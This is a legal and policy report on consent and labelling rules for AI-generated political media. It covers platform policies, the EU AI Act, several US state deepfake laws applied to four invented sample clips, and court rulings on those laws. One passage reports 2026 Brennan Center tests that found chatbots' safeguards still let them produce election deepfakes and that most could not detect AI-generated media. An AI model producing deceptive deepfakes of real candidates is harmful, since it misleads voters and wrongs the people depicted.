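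| Rule, with date of the wording | Does consent remove the need for a label? | Does lack of consent help to get it removed? | If the publisher does not disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, political ads (June 2026) | No | Not under the ad policy | Meta rejects the ad; penalties for repeat failures |
| Meta, ordinary posts (2026) | No | Not by itself | Possible penalties |
| Google, election ads (July 2024) | No | Not under the ad policy | Warning at least seven days before any suspension |
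| YouTube, uploads (2026) | Only for a person's own cloned voice in voiceovers and dubs | Yes, weighed against satire, disclosure and public interest | YouTube adds a label; removal or lost revenue for persistent failure |
| TikTok, ads (September 2025) | No | Yes | TikTok rejects or restricts the ad |
| X, manipulated media (2023) | No labelling duty; the test was deception and harm | Not by itself | X could label or remove deceptive media |

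### Consent checks before generation

A toolmaker can ask for consent before the video exists. For its most accurate clones, ElevenLabs, the company that built Jennifer Wexton's AI voice, has had the speaker read a short text aloud, which software compares with the customer's uploaded recordings. For its quicker clones, which need about a minute of audio, customers have only had to confirm that they hold the rights to the voice, which is no better evidence of consent than an aide's word.

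A live reading is good evidence that the speaker took part in making the clone, but it does not show that they approved any script. It also excludes people with some of the best reasons for wanting a clone, since neither Wexton nor the jailed Khan could easily have completed one.

In early 2024 ElevenLabs announced a "no-go voices" safeguard to block clones of candidates in presidential and prime ministerial elections, starting with the United States and the United Kingdom. The safeguard blocks particular people, so a candidate's permission might not lift it. As described, it did not cover most politicians, including candidates for Congress.

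The October 2025 usage policies of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, go further by prohibiting political campaigning. They separately prohibit using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. A campaign that used OpenAI's tools to make a video of its own candidate, with the candidate's consent, would comply with the likeness rule but still break the ban on campaigning.

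OpenAI has set different consent rules for video and still images. When it launched the video app Sora 2 in autumn 2025, people had to record themselves before others could insert them into videos, and they could later withdraw access. The app blocked depictions of public figures who had not opted in. For still images, OpenAI decided in March 2025 to let ChatGPT depict adult public figures unless they opted out, so a politician who did nothing could be depicted without having agreed.

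Synthesia, a British company that sells AI video presenters, has the strictest consent rules. It requires people to record their consent before it builds an avatar of them, and its published ethics policy rules out re-enacting anyone without explicit consent, even a politician in a satire. That principle does not exclude a candidate who consents. But Synthesia would decline to make the Obama warning video, which YouTube's privacy rules would probably protect.

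Promises like these do not reliably stop election deepfakes. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and ran follow-up tests in October. The models consistently challenged election conspiracy theories in conversation, but Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that their safeguards still had significant flaws and that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, including their own. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a campaign video is real may therefore get a wrong answer, even if the same chatbot generated the video.

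### How often the labels appear

Independent tests in 2025 found that platforms failed to label most AI content, even in easy cases. That October, the *Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video, with metadata identifying it as AI-generated, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. In a larger audit the same month, the trade publication Indicator posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled about 30% of them.

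YouTube and Meta have both expanded automatic detection since then, so the rates may have improved. The audits tested general content whose uploaders had not declared the AI. They didn't measure how often platforms label political ads or compare media made with and without the subject's consent. The closest evidence on ads is the Wesleyan Media Project's finding that most AI-made ads carried no notice, but that finding covers advertisers' notices, not platforms' labels.

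Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that users saw labels on more than 360 million pieces of Facebook content over 29 days in October 2024. It does not estimate how much AI content went unlabelled in the same period, so the total does not show what share was labelled.

The Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's content decisions, has criticised the system behind those labels in a case about a video of damaged buildings in Haifa during the June 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran. The video was overlaid with the words "Live now - Haifa". Fact-checkers had identified what appeared to be the same video as AI-generated, but Meta left the post up because it found no breach of its misinformation policy, according to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict*.

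In March 2026 the Oversight Board found that Meta depended too heavily on users declaring their own AI content and on staff reviewing the few cases that reached them. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Board called those methods "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" for the scale and speed of AI-generated material, especially in a crisis. It pointed to C2PA metadata as a way to identify more AI-generated content.

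The Haifa video depicted no politician, but the weakness the Board described is probably worse for consented media. A candidate depicted in a rival's deepfake has a strong reason to report it, but a candidate whose own campaign publishes an unlabelled clone of them does not. Since the campaign has also chosen not to declare the clone, viewers will see no label unless the platform's software, a journalist or an opponent catches it.

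## Four sample videos checked against the rules

Four invented clips show how differently the rules can treat the same video. In each case, the campaign of a candidate for state office made a 30-second clip with a third-party generative AI tool and paid to run it on Facebook from 12 October 2026, 22 days before the US election of 3 November.

- Clip A: a candidate who speaks no Spanish writes a message in English, approves the translation and signs off the finished video, in which a clone of the candidate delivers the message in fluent Spanish.
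- Clip B: the candidate's opponent, apparently filmed in secret, promises to close a veterans' clinic. The opponent never said it and agreed to nothing, and the clip has no label.
- Clip C: a former party leader who died in 2014 sits at a desk and endorses the party's 2026 candidate by name. The leader's children signed a licence.
- Clip D: the opponent, 12 metres tall, eats the town hall brick by brick while singing about property tax in a cloned voice. The opponent did not agree to this either.

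The four states are Minnesota, where the offence depends on lack of consent; Arizona, where the outcome depends on intent to injure; Colorado, where consent makes no difference; and California, which has a rule for candidates who portray themselves. The platform is Meta. Because Meta refuses this kind of advertising in the EU, the EU answers cover a hypothetical in which a European party made the same clip in the same month and posted it on its own website.

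### Clip A: the candidate's own clone speaks Spanish

In the EU, the party must label clip A. The deciding words in Article 3(60) are "falsely appear to a person to be authentic". The clip looks like a recording of the candidate speaking Spanish, which never happened, and the signed approval doesn't change that.

The campaign does not need to label the video in Minnesota, because the offence requires dissemination "without the consent of the depicted individual". It does not need to in Arizona either, because nobody meant to injure the candidate's reputation. Montana's law is similar to Arizona's but also covers an intent to deceive voters, so it could require a label.

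Colorado requires a label because the campaign knows that "the depicted candidate did not say or do" what the clip shows. The campaign could draw two arguments against this from the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024). First, the act covers AI content only if the use of AI "alters the meaning or significance" that a reasonable person would take from it, and a faithful translation arguably keeps the meaning. That is a fair defence for dubbing a speech the candidate gave, but it is weaker here because there was no original speech and the fluent Spanish is part of what viewers take from the clip. Second, the act's opening declaration compares a deepfake to a video recorded under duress, which hardly describes a clip the candidate approved. But the operative section has no exception for approval, and a court would probably follow that section over the declaration.

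The candidate has no reason to complain about clip A, but the opponent does. In Colorado, only the depicted candidate can sue, but anyone who believes the law has been violated can file a complaint with the secretary of state.

California also requires a label, because AB 502 exempts "a candidate portraying themselves" only if the content is labeled. Meta requires disclosure because the clip shows a real person saying something they did not say.

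### Clip B: an unlabelled attack on an opponent

Clip B breaches Article 50(4) of the EU rules the first time someone views it. A label would cure that breach, but the opponent could still bring claims under data protection law or national personality rights.

In Minnesota, publishing clip B is a crime with or without a label, because the opponent did not consent and the campaign meant to injure a candidate. State law also makes it a crime to enter into "a contract or other agreement to disseminate" such a deepfake. An agency that books the advertising could therefore also be guilty if it knew the clip was a deepfake or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

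Arizona and Colorado would both allow the clip with a proper label. In Arizona, the result depends on the phrase "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake". The statute, as published by the Arizona Legislature, applies to "a person that acts as a creator", so it may not cover a supporter who only shares the finished clip. In Colorado, the result depends on the same words as for clip A. The opponent's refusal doesn't affect the duty to label the clip there, just as the candidate's approval didn't.

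California prohibits clip B in the last 30 days before the election. The campaign knows the promise is false, which is enough for "malice", and a plan to close a clinic "would be material to a voter's electoral decisions". The ordinary label wouldn't make the clip lawful, because it protects only candidates who portray themselves. Meta rejects the ad for lack of disclosure. If the campaign disclosed its use of AI, the ad would meet Meta's disclosure rule, but the clip would still be unlawful in Minnesota and California.

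### Clip C: a dead leader's endorsement

The party must label clip C in the EU, regardless of what the family signed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued on 20 July, list "digital replicas of real or deceased actors" among the uses of AI likely to make content falsely appear authentic. The passage concerns films, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a politician. Many viewers will know that the leader is dead, but the party must also consider those who don't.

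Most of the American rules don't cover this clip because they protect candidates. Arizona's law covers a deepfake "of that candidate who is on that ballot". Colorado's definition of "candidate" includes people running for federal office and current officeholders, but the dead leader is neither. AB 502 covers candidates and elected officials, so it probably doesn't cover a long-dead leader. But if a political committee pays for the ad in California, the ad needs the separate AI notice that AB 2355 requires.

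Minnesota is the difficult case. Its statute defines the "depicted individual" as someone in a deepfake who appears to say or do something they did not, and doesn't limit this to living people. Only that individual can consent, so the law, read literally, makes the campaign guilty even though the children signed a licence. The law has no safe harbour for labelled videos.

The campaign would have two defences. A court might decide that "individual" means a living person, since courts tend to read criminal laws narrowly. The clip might also fail the test of being "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it", because someone who died in 2014 could not have endorsed a 2026 candidate. The second defence would be much weaker if the leader only praised the party and the clip could pass for old footage. Without proof that the leader approved such a video while alive, a cautious campaign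 would not run it in Minnesota.

Meta requires disclosure, since the leader was a real person and never said these words.

### Clip D: an obvious parody

Clip D needs no label under the AI Act. The European Commission excludes scenes that defy the laws of nature and "have no potential to mislead". Its examples include a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and mice arguing about cheese. The cloned voice is more realistic than the giant, so someone who heard only the song might be fooled. The Commission doesn't expect the party to plan for copies that other people spread beyond the foreseeable audience. But if the party itself released the song as audio, it would have to assess that file separately.

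The result depends on the scene being impossible. If the clip showed the opponent asleep at a real council meeting, it could count as a deepfake even if the party meant it as a joke. The party would then have to give at least the discreet notice that the Act requires for evident satire.

In Minnesota, which has no satire exemption, the campaign is safe because no reasonable person would believe the scene. Arizona and Colorado both exempt "satire or parody", and California exempts content that a reasonable person would understand as satire or parody. None of these exemptions depends on the opponent's consent.

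Meta's rule is stricter. It covers realistic audio of a real person saying something they did not say, so the cloned voice probably requires disclosure even though nobody could mistake the pictures for a recording.

### The answers side by side

| | A: own clone in Spanish | B: unlabelled attack | C: dead leader's endorsement | D: obvious parody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Needs a label: "falsely appear to a person to be authentic" | Unlawful until labelled: same words | Needs a label: same words | No label: "no potential to mislead" |
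| Minnesota | No label: the candidate consented | A crime even with a label: "without the consent of the depicted individual" | Possibly a crime even with a label: the family is not the "depicted individual" | No offence: not "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it" |
| Arizona | No label: no intent to injure | Unlawful until labelled: "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake" | Not covered: the leader is not "on that ballot" | Exempt: "satire or parody" |
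| Colorado | Needs a label: "did not say or do" | Unlawful until labelled: same words | Not covered: the leader is not a "candidate" | Exempt: "satire or parody" |
| California | Needs a label: "a candidate portraying themselves" | Prohibited even with an ordinary label: "material to a voter's electoral decisions" | Probably outside AB 502; a committee needs the AB 2355 notice | Exempt from AB 502 as obvious satire |
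| Meta's ad rule | Needs disclosure | Meta rejects it until the campaign discloses | Needs disclosure | Probably needs disclosure because of the voice |

### Counting back from election day

All four clips ran on 12 October, inside every window that applies. A clip that ran earlier could fall outside a window. 31 October is 3 days before the 3 November election, 30 September is 34, 31 August is 64 and 31 July is 95.

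| Window | Calculation | Opens |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 25 days before 31 July (95 + 25) | 6 July |
| 90 days | 26 days before 31 August (64 + 26) | 5 August |
| 30 days | 27 days before 31 October (3 + 27) | 4 October |

A clip posted on 20 July appears 106 days before the election, so it falls inside the 120-day window but outside the 90-day and 30-day windows. The 120-day window comes from a summary of AB 2839, the blocked California law, in LegiPlex, a database of bills. The 30-day window replaced the 120-day one. Arizona and Colorado use 90 days for the general election, as does the disclosure act passed by the Vermont Legislature (2026).

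Colorado's law applies to anyone who distributes, publishes or "displays" an unlabelled deepfake, so even a campaign that posted clip A on 20 July should label it or take it down by 5 August. A separate 60-day window applies before Colorado's primary, but that election was in June.

The start dates in Tennessee and Minnesota are easy to get wrong. Tennessee's law, in force since 1 July 2026, covers incumbents all year and candidates who do not already hold office for 120 days. PRIA's *Tennessee HB 1513* explains that those days are counted back from the start of voting, so if voting began on 14 October, the window would have opened on 16 June. Minnesota's offence applies once absentee voting has started, which for the August primary would normally have been by 20 July. Clip B could therefore be a crime there while Arizona's and Colorado's general-election windows were still closed.

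### Working out the largest fine

Suppose a European party orders clip B from a small advertising agency and leaves every decision about AI to the agency. The agency is then the deployer. The Act limits fines to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized enterprises. If the agency's turnover is €2 million a year, its maximum fine is €60,000.

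A large agency with a turnover of €800 million would face a maximum of €24 million, because 3% of its turnover is the higher of the two limits. The limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

A small party that makes the clip itself could face a higher maximum fine than the agency. The percentage applies to an "undertaking", which in EU law means a body engaged in economic activity, and the lower cap is for small enterprises. If a party with an income of €2 million is neither an undertaking nor a small enterprise, its theoretical maximum is €15 million. The Commission's explanation of the penalties doesn't settle whether a party counts as either. Any fine must still be proportionate, so a regulator could not reasonably impose one close to €15 million.

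In Minnesota, the maximum fine for a first conviction over clip B is $1,000. A convicted candidate for state or local office can also go to jail and must forfeit the nomination or the office.

Colorado sets a minimum civil penalty but no maximum. When a campaign has paid to promote an unlabelled deepfake, the hearing officer must impose a penalty of at least 10% of the amount spent. A campaign that spent $60,000 promoting clip A would owe at least $6,000, even though its own candidate had approved the clip. Without paid promotion, the minimum is $100 per violation.

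### Court orders that affect these answers

A federal court blocked AB 2839, which AB 502 replaced. The order concerned the old wording, so it doesn't by itself stop anyone from enforcing the new text, though the new text may face the same objections.

Montana's law is blocked only for Accountability in State Government, a political committee, and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* dates the preliminary injunction to 16 September 2026. Any other campaign running clip A in Montana still has to follow the law, although the headline of Lutey (2026), *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, could suggest a wider order.

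Minnesota's law is still enforceable. The social media company X Corp. has challenged it on free-speech grounds, but FindLaw reports that the case is on hold. MultiState's July 2026 overview listed only California and Hawaii as states whose laws courts had blocked, not Arizona or Colorado.

### Two mistakes to avoid

The commonest mistakes are treating the subject's release as a substitute for a label and treating a label as a substitute for a release.

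The candidate's signature is enough for clip A in Minnesota, but the clip still needs a label in the EU, Colorado and California, and disclosure on Meta. Tennessee requires a video with sound to carry the notice "This communication contains fake content depicting actions and speech that did not occur". Few candidates will want that over a message they wrote themselves, so a campaign there may be especially tempted to assume that the signature exempts it. But the duty depends on what the candidate actually said or did, and the summaries of the law mention no exception for approval.

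For clip B, a large enough notice makes up for the opponent's refusal under the deepfake laws of Arizona and Colorado, but not in Minnesota or California. Tennessee again has a separate rule, because its ELVIS Act protects people's voices and likenesses whether or not a deepfake has a label. According to Recording Law's *Tennessee Deepfake Laws* (2026), knowing unauthorised use is a misdemeanour that can bring nearly a year in jail and a fine of up to $2,500. The act exempts criticism and parody as far as the First Amendment protects them, so the campaign might still have a defence. A label can also help with a narrower exemption for works that represent people as themselves, which does not apply if the work falsely seems to be an authentic recording.

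## Court rulings on state deepfake laws

The answers for the four sample clips hold only while the statutes behind them stay in force. Satirists, platforms and campaigners have sued California, Hawaii, Minnesota and Montana over their deepfake laws, mostly on First Amendment free-speech grounds. Trial judges have ruled against three of those states. As of early December 2026, no appeals court had decided in any of these cases whether a state may ban a political deepfake or require a label on one.

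| Case | Law | Position in early December 2026 | Whom the order protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kohls v. Bonta* | California AB 2655, on platforms | Permanent injunction, August 2025; California has appealed, with no decision reported | X Corp. and Rumble |
| *Kohls v. Bonta* | California AB 2839, on speakers | Permanent injunction, August 2025; the legislature has since rewritten the section | Christopher Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert |
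| *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* | Hawaii Act 191 | Permanent injunction, January 2026 | Anyone the state officials in the case might have pursued |
| *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* | Montana's 2025 law | Preliminary injunction, September 2026 | The committee and its treasurer |
| *Kohls v. Ellison* | Minnesota section 609.771 | Appeals court refused an injunction, February 2026 | Nobody |
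| *X Corp. v. Ellison* | Minnesota section 609.771 | On hold | Nobody |

### How courts test a law about speech

A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message, a test the Supreme Court put in its current form in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Election deepfake laws are content-based almost by definition, because they cover a fake video of a candidate but not an equally convincing one of a film star. Courts presume that content-based laws are unconstitutional.

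A state can overcome the presumption only by passing strict scrutiny, which requires it to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. It must also show that less restrictive alternatives would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier", as the Supreme Court put it in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014). Because the state bears the burden of proof, a thin legislative record counts against it.

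Viewpoint discrimination is a more serious fault. A law that banned fakes harming a candidate but allowed fakes flattering one would discriminate by viewpoint. In *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), a trademark case, the Supreme Court refused to uphold a viewpoint-based law on the ground that some of its applications were acceptable. A rule based on consent can separate praise from criticism in much the same way as an explicit ban on criticism, because candidates tend to agree to flattering videos and refuse hostile ones.

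A mandatory label also raises the problem of compelled speech, since the publisher has to say something it would rather leave out. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny here too, but they are more lenient with some factual notices in commercial advertising and with disclosures about campaign money. They review campaign disclosures under "exacting scrutiny", which requires an important state interest, a substantial relation between that interest and the disclosure, and narrow tailoring, but not the least restrictive means. Much of the argument over labels is about which test applies.

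A challenger can attack a law "on its face", asking the court to strike it down entirely, or "as applied", asking the court to rule only on how it applies to the challenger's own speech. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a facial challenge to a speech law succeeds if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones.

The First Amendment generally protects lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor. In the lead opinion, four justices refused to treat falsehood as a general category of unprotected speech, and two more agreed with the result under a less strict test. States may still punish particular kinds of lies, such as defamation, fraud and impersonating an officer, where the law has long recognised a specific harm. A state therefore can't defend a deepfake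 law just by proving that the videos are false. It has to tie the law to one of those recognised harms or meet the test for restricting protected speech.

### The Kohls video and the 2024 injunction

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos under the name Mr Reagan, put "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" on X and YouTube. He had altered the audio of an ad for Harris, then the vice president and a presidential candidate, so that she seemed to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video the same day without calling it a parody, in a post that drew more than 100 million views. Two days later Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in such an ad "should be illegal".

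Newsom signed AB 2655 and AB 2839 on 17 September. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the case page of the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. AB 2655 had been before the legislature since February, so the bills weren't simply a response to his video.

AB 2839 applied to speakers and banned them from maliciously spreading fakes likely to harm a candidate. It exempted labeled fakes in which candidates portrayed themselves and labeled satire of anyone.

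On 2 October 2024, John Mendez, a judge on the federal trial court for eastern California, blocked nearly all of AB 2839 in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). The state had argued that the law punished knowing falsehoods that cause real harm, which *Alvarez* allows. Mendez answered that AB 2839 didn't require harm, only that a fake be likely to damage something as loose as "electoral prospects". In his view, the harms that *Alvarez* recognises don't include damage to electoral integrity in general. He called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and said the state had less restrictive options, including public rebuttal and existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement.

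One part of Mendez's reasoning is weaker. He relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) for the point that the Constitution protects even deliberate lies about the government. But *Sullivan* also lets an official recover damages for a defamatory falsehood if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. AB 2839 borrowed that standard of fault without requiring the other elements of defamation, above all actual injury to someone's reputation.

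The satire label had to stay on screen throughout the video, in type at least as large as the largest other text. On Kohls's video, it would have covered the whole frame. Mendez held that a notice that size drowns out the message and would fail even the less strict test for campaign disclosures. His objection in 2024 was mainly to the burden, and he wrote that labelling requirements, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster".

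The only part of AB 2839 to survive the injunction was a disclosure rule for media made with the subject's consent. Candidates who portrayed themselves in audio-only recordings had to disclose the manipulation at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes, which the judge found reasonable. The rule can't have had much practical effect, because candidates needed the disclosure only to be exempt from a prohibition he had just blocked.

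### Section 230 and the law on platforms

AB 2655, which applied to large online platforms, failed on different grounds. Once a user reported deceptive election content, the platform had 36 hours to reply and 72 hours to remove or label whatever the law covered. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, blocks such duties. It forbids treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it overrides conflicting state law.

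Everyone agreed that X and Rumble, a video site, were online services and that their users had provided the content. The dispute was whether AB 2655 treated the sites as publishers. Mendez ruled from the bench on 5 August 2025 that it did, because deciding whether to take down a post is a publisher's work and adding a label is much like editing. He also struck down the duty to provide a reporting channel, partly because another clause of Section 230 protects services that give people the means to restrict objectionable material. According to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025), he said none of the statute could be salvaged.

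The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), issued on 20 August, bars enforcement of the law against X Corp. and Rumble and leaves their First Amendment claims undecided. California then agreed with Kohls and the other content creators not to enforce the law against any online service that Section 230 covers. That agreement lapses if the appeals court vacates the judgment.

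Under this ruling, a state cannot require a platform to label a user's deepfake of a politician, whether or not the politician consented to it. But Section 230 does not protect a campaign for a video it made itself, because the immunity covers only information provided by someone else. Congress can still write an exception to the immunity.

California appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that the state filed its argument for reviving AB 2655 in January 2026. The state contends that the law doesn't treat platforms as publishers because it gives them no editorial choice and requires them to remove or label any reported video that meets its definition. The state also argues that the law might cover some platforms that don't moderate content at all.

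In its answering brief, from the law firm Cahill (2026), X argues that the choice remains, because someone still has to decide whether a video meets the definition. In one of its examples, a Harris campaign account posted a clip of JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president. Vance says that "sometimes the shoe fits" when Democrats call Republicans anti-union, and the clip stops just before he exempts himself and Donald Trump. Every word is real, and X asks whether the edit makes the clip a deceptive fake.

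Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) says that Rumble's users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, which its staff review by hand, and that at least 866 people would count as candidates under the law in the 2026 cycle. The platforms seem to have the stronger argument. The Ninth Circuit has repeatedly treated decisions about removing users' posts as publishing, and California's theory would let a state escape Section 230 by making its commands stricter. Even if California won, the free-speech claims would remain. The appeal concerns only AB 2655, not the ban on speakers.

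### The 2025 judgment on California's ban

Mendez made the injunction against AB 2839 permanent on 29 August 2025 in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). By then The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who posts political humour, had joined Kohls as plaintiffs.

The judge accepted that California had a compelling interest. The legislature had pointed to the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, and the state's expert gave evidence that political deepfakes can confuse voters and lead some not to vote. But he now found that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint as well as by content. It punished fakes that could harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, but not fakes that helped a candidate or promoted confidence. Because that flaw affected every use of the law, California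 couldn't save it by pointing to cases of real fraud or defamation.

The law also let candidates publish deceptive fakes of themselves with a label, while other people had that option only for satire. California offered to drop the type-size rule if the court kept the label for satire. Mendez refused because even a smaller label would single out jokes and leave fakes that do more harm unlabelled. He applied the same reasoning to candidates, finding that the state had shown no special interest in labelling the media they make of themselves. This reversed his 2024 view of the audio label, which he now rejected because it applied to only one class of speaker.

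For consented media, the most important finding in these cases is Mendez's holding that a state can't justify requiring a label only from candidates who portray themselves when its aim is to stop deception generally. He did not hold that candidates have a right to publish unlabelled clones of themselves. A duty to label every realistic fake would avoid the objection to singling out candidates, though it would still be compelled speech. AB 502, the 2026 replacement, still reserves its ordinary label for candidates who portray themselves.

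On narrow tailoring, Mendez listed measures California could have tried. It could have confined the law to lies about when, where and how to vote, or to falsehoods that actually intimidate or obstruct voters. It could have allowed only candidates who had suffered harm to sue, whereas AB 2839 let any recipient sue. It could have paid for public education about AI, or relied on fact-checking tools such as Community Notes and Grok, X's chatbot. The suggestion to rely on Grok looks weak now, because chatbots did poorly at spotting AI-generated media in the Brennan Center's 2026 tests.

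California's main defence on satire was that AB 2839 didn't cover it, because an obvious joke doesn't look like an authentic record. But the plaintiffs showed that people had mistaken their work for the real thing, and California had argued in 2024 that a voter could have taken the Harris video as genuine. The law's labelling requirement could therefore apply to satire, and Mendez concluded that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". He applied strict scrutiny to the requirement, though in 2024 he had found it unnecessary to decide which test applied.

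The judge also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please supporters and repel everyone else, so whether it harms the candidate depends on who is watching. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris video broke the law.

The order protects only the three plaintiffs, whereas the 2024 injunction had no such limit. The change may be due to *Trump v. CASA*, in which the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that federal judges probably lack the power to grant relief beyond what the plaintiffs need.

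### Hawaii's label for everyone

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down Hawaii's Act 191 on 30 January 2026 in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, in its *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), even though the act avoided some of California's mistakes. The act covered fakes that risked harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters", so a flattering clone could fall within it. It made no exception for the depicted person's consent, and any speaker could use its label.

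The plaintiffs were The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics and religion. O'Brien wanted to publish AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs, one of which read "Satire and parody require labels". Nobody had prosecuted either of them, so they first had to show standing, the right to bring the case. Someone who challenges a speech law before it is enforced against them must intend to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and must face a credible threat of enforcement. Hawaii argued that the Act didn't cover satire but never promised not to enforce it against them, which the court held was enough to make the threat credible.

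The court found that Hawaii's Act was content-based, as the state largely conceded, and that it favoured broadcasters and online services over other speakers. The court accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but noted that the record didn't show whether legislators had considered any real example of a deepfake affecting an election. The record also didn't support the legislators' claim that deepfakes are linked to electoral violence.

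The court found that Act 191 was not narrowly tailored. Hawaii's own expert agreed that people with better media literacy are more likely to spot political deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching it would cost more than a ban. The court replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. Hawaii had also conceded that defamation law would cover much of what the Act restricted, and it already had a law against false information about voting times and places. The state offered no evidence that these laws were inadequate.

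The court treated the Act's safe harbour for labelled media as compelled speech, so the safe harbour did not save the Act. The label had to use letters as large as the largest text in the video, and edited media had to cite its original sources. The court held that requiring this of non-commercial speech triggers strict scrutiny, even if the aim is only transparency. It also found the Act far too broad, since the state admitted that it could apply to a private message seen by one person.

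In footnote 16, the court considered whether the Act discriminated by viewpoint. It did not do so on its face, because it covered helpful and hurtful fakes alike. But the court thought enforcement would probably be one-sided, since "nobody will sue" when a fake moves votes in their favour. This applies especially to media made with the subject's consent. A candidate who approved a clone will never complain about it, so a law that relies on complaints from depicted people will catch mostly hostile material, even if its wording is neutral.

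However, the footnote does not account for the rival candidate. A clone that makes one candidate more attractive may take votes from the other, and Act 191 let state officials, voters' groups and any candidate likely to suffer injury seek a court order. So how one-sided enforcement becomes depends on who may sue and how willing they are. The remark was also unnecessary to the result, because a content-based law faces strict scrutiny whether or not it discriminates by viewpoint.

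The injunction binds the state officials in the case and, unlike the California and Montana orders, does not limit its protection to the plaintiffs. The January ruling did not consider the consent-based law that the state passed in July.

### Montana's altered flyers

On 16 September 2026, Accountability in State Government won a preliminary injunction against Montana's 2025 law. It was a different kind of plaintiff, a political committee of the sort that campaign disclosure rules normally bind, and its case concerned altered flyers rather than parody videos.

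A plaintiff usually gets such an order by showing that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour it. The order rests on a prediction made before trial, and Montana may still defend the law in full. The relief covers only the committee and its treasurer, so it doesn't settle for everyone whether the law's phrase "or otherwise deceive a voter" covers media that the candidate approved.

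### Minnesota, where nobody has decided the merits

Minnesota's offence depends on lack of consent, but the rulings so far have not decided whether the statute is constitutional.

Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had shared his videos. In January 2025 the federal trial court refused to block it. The court found that Kohls lacked standing because he labelled his videos as parody, while the statute covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. Franson had waited about 16 months after the law's enactment to sue, and the court thought this delay inconsistent with a claim of urgent harm. In February 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit also refused an injunction because of delay.

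Delay affects only whether a plaintiff deserves emergency relief, so the Minnesota law could still fail after a full hearing. The trial court found that Kohls's parody label put his videos outside the law, which helped to defeat his case, whereas the Hawaii court let The Babylon Bee sue because readers had mistaken its openly satirical work for news. Satirists in Minnesota have some reassurance that a clear parody title protects them, but only while the title stays attached, and it can easily be lost, as when Musk reposted the Harris video without it.

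Standing is also the preliminary question in *X Corp. v. Ellison*, X Corp.'s challenge to the statute. It depends on whether a company that hosts other people's videos faces a real threat of prosecution under a law aimed at those who knowingly or recklessly disseminate deepfakes. X Corp. has not obtained a ruling on its free-speech claim.

When a court reaches the merits, Minnesota will have to address *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014). In that case the Eighth Circuit struck down another Minnesota law, which punished knowingly false statements about ballot questions, and relied on counter-speech as the better remedy. Minnesota can answer that its deepfake law is narrower because it concerns the fabricated speech and conduct of a real person who did not consent. Opponents can reply that the consent requirement gives politicians a veto over their critics, because a candidate can permit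 flattering fakes and refuse hostile ones, making only the hostile ones criminal. No court has yet ruled on that argument.

### The states' best arguments

The courts' preferred alternative to a ban is counter-speech, and the states' best reply is that there may not be time for it. In the 2024 injunction, Mendez quoted Justice Louis Brandeis's defence of more speech over enforced silence, which begins with the condition "If there be time". A campaign that can rebut a fake in July may be unable to rebut one that reaches voters the night before they vote, and the expert for both California and Hawaii testified that convincing fakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up. A law against lies about polling times would have covered the calls in Biden's voice, but not a fabricated promise to close a clinic. The timing argument supports a short window much better than California's original 120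 days or Hawaii's nine months. States must also answer the plaintiffs' evidence that written falsehoods, which states generally can't ban, spread quickly too.

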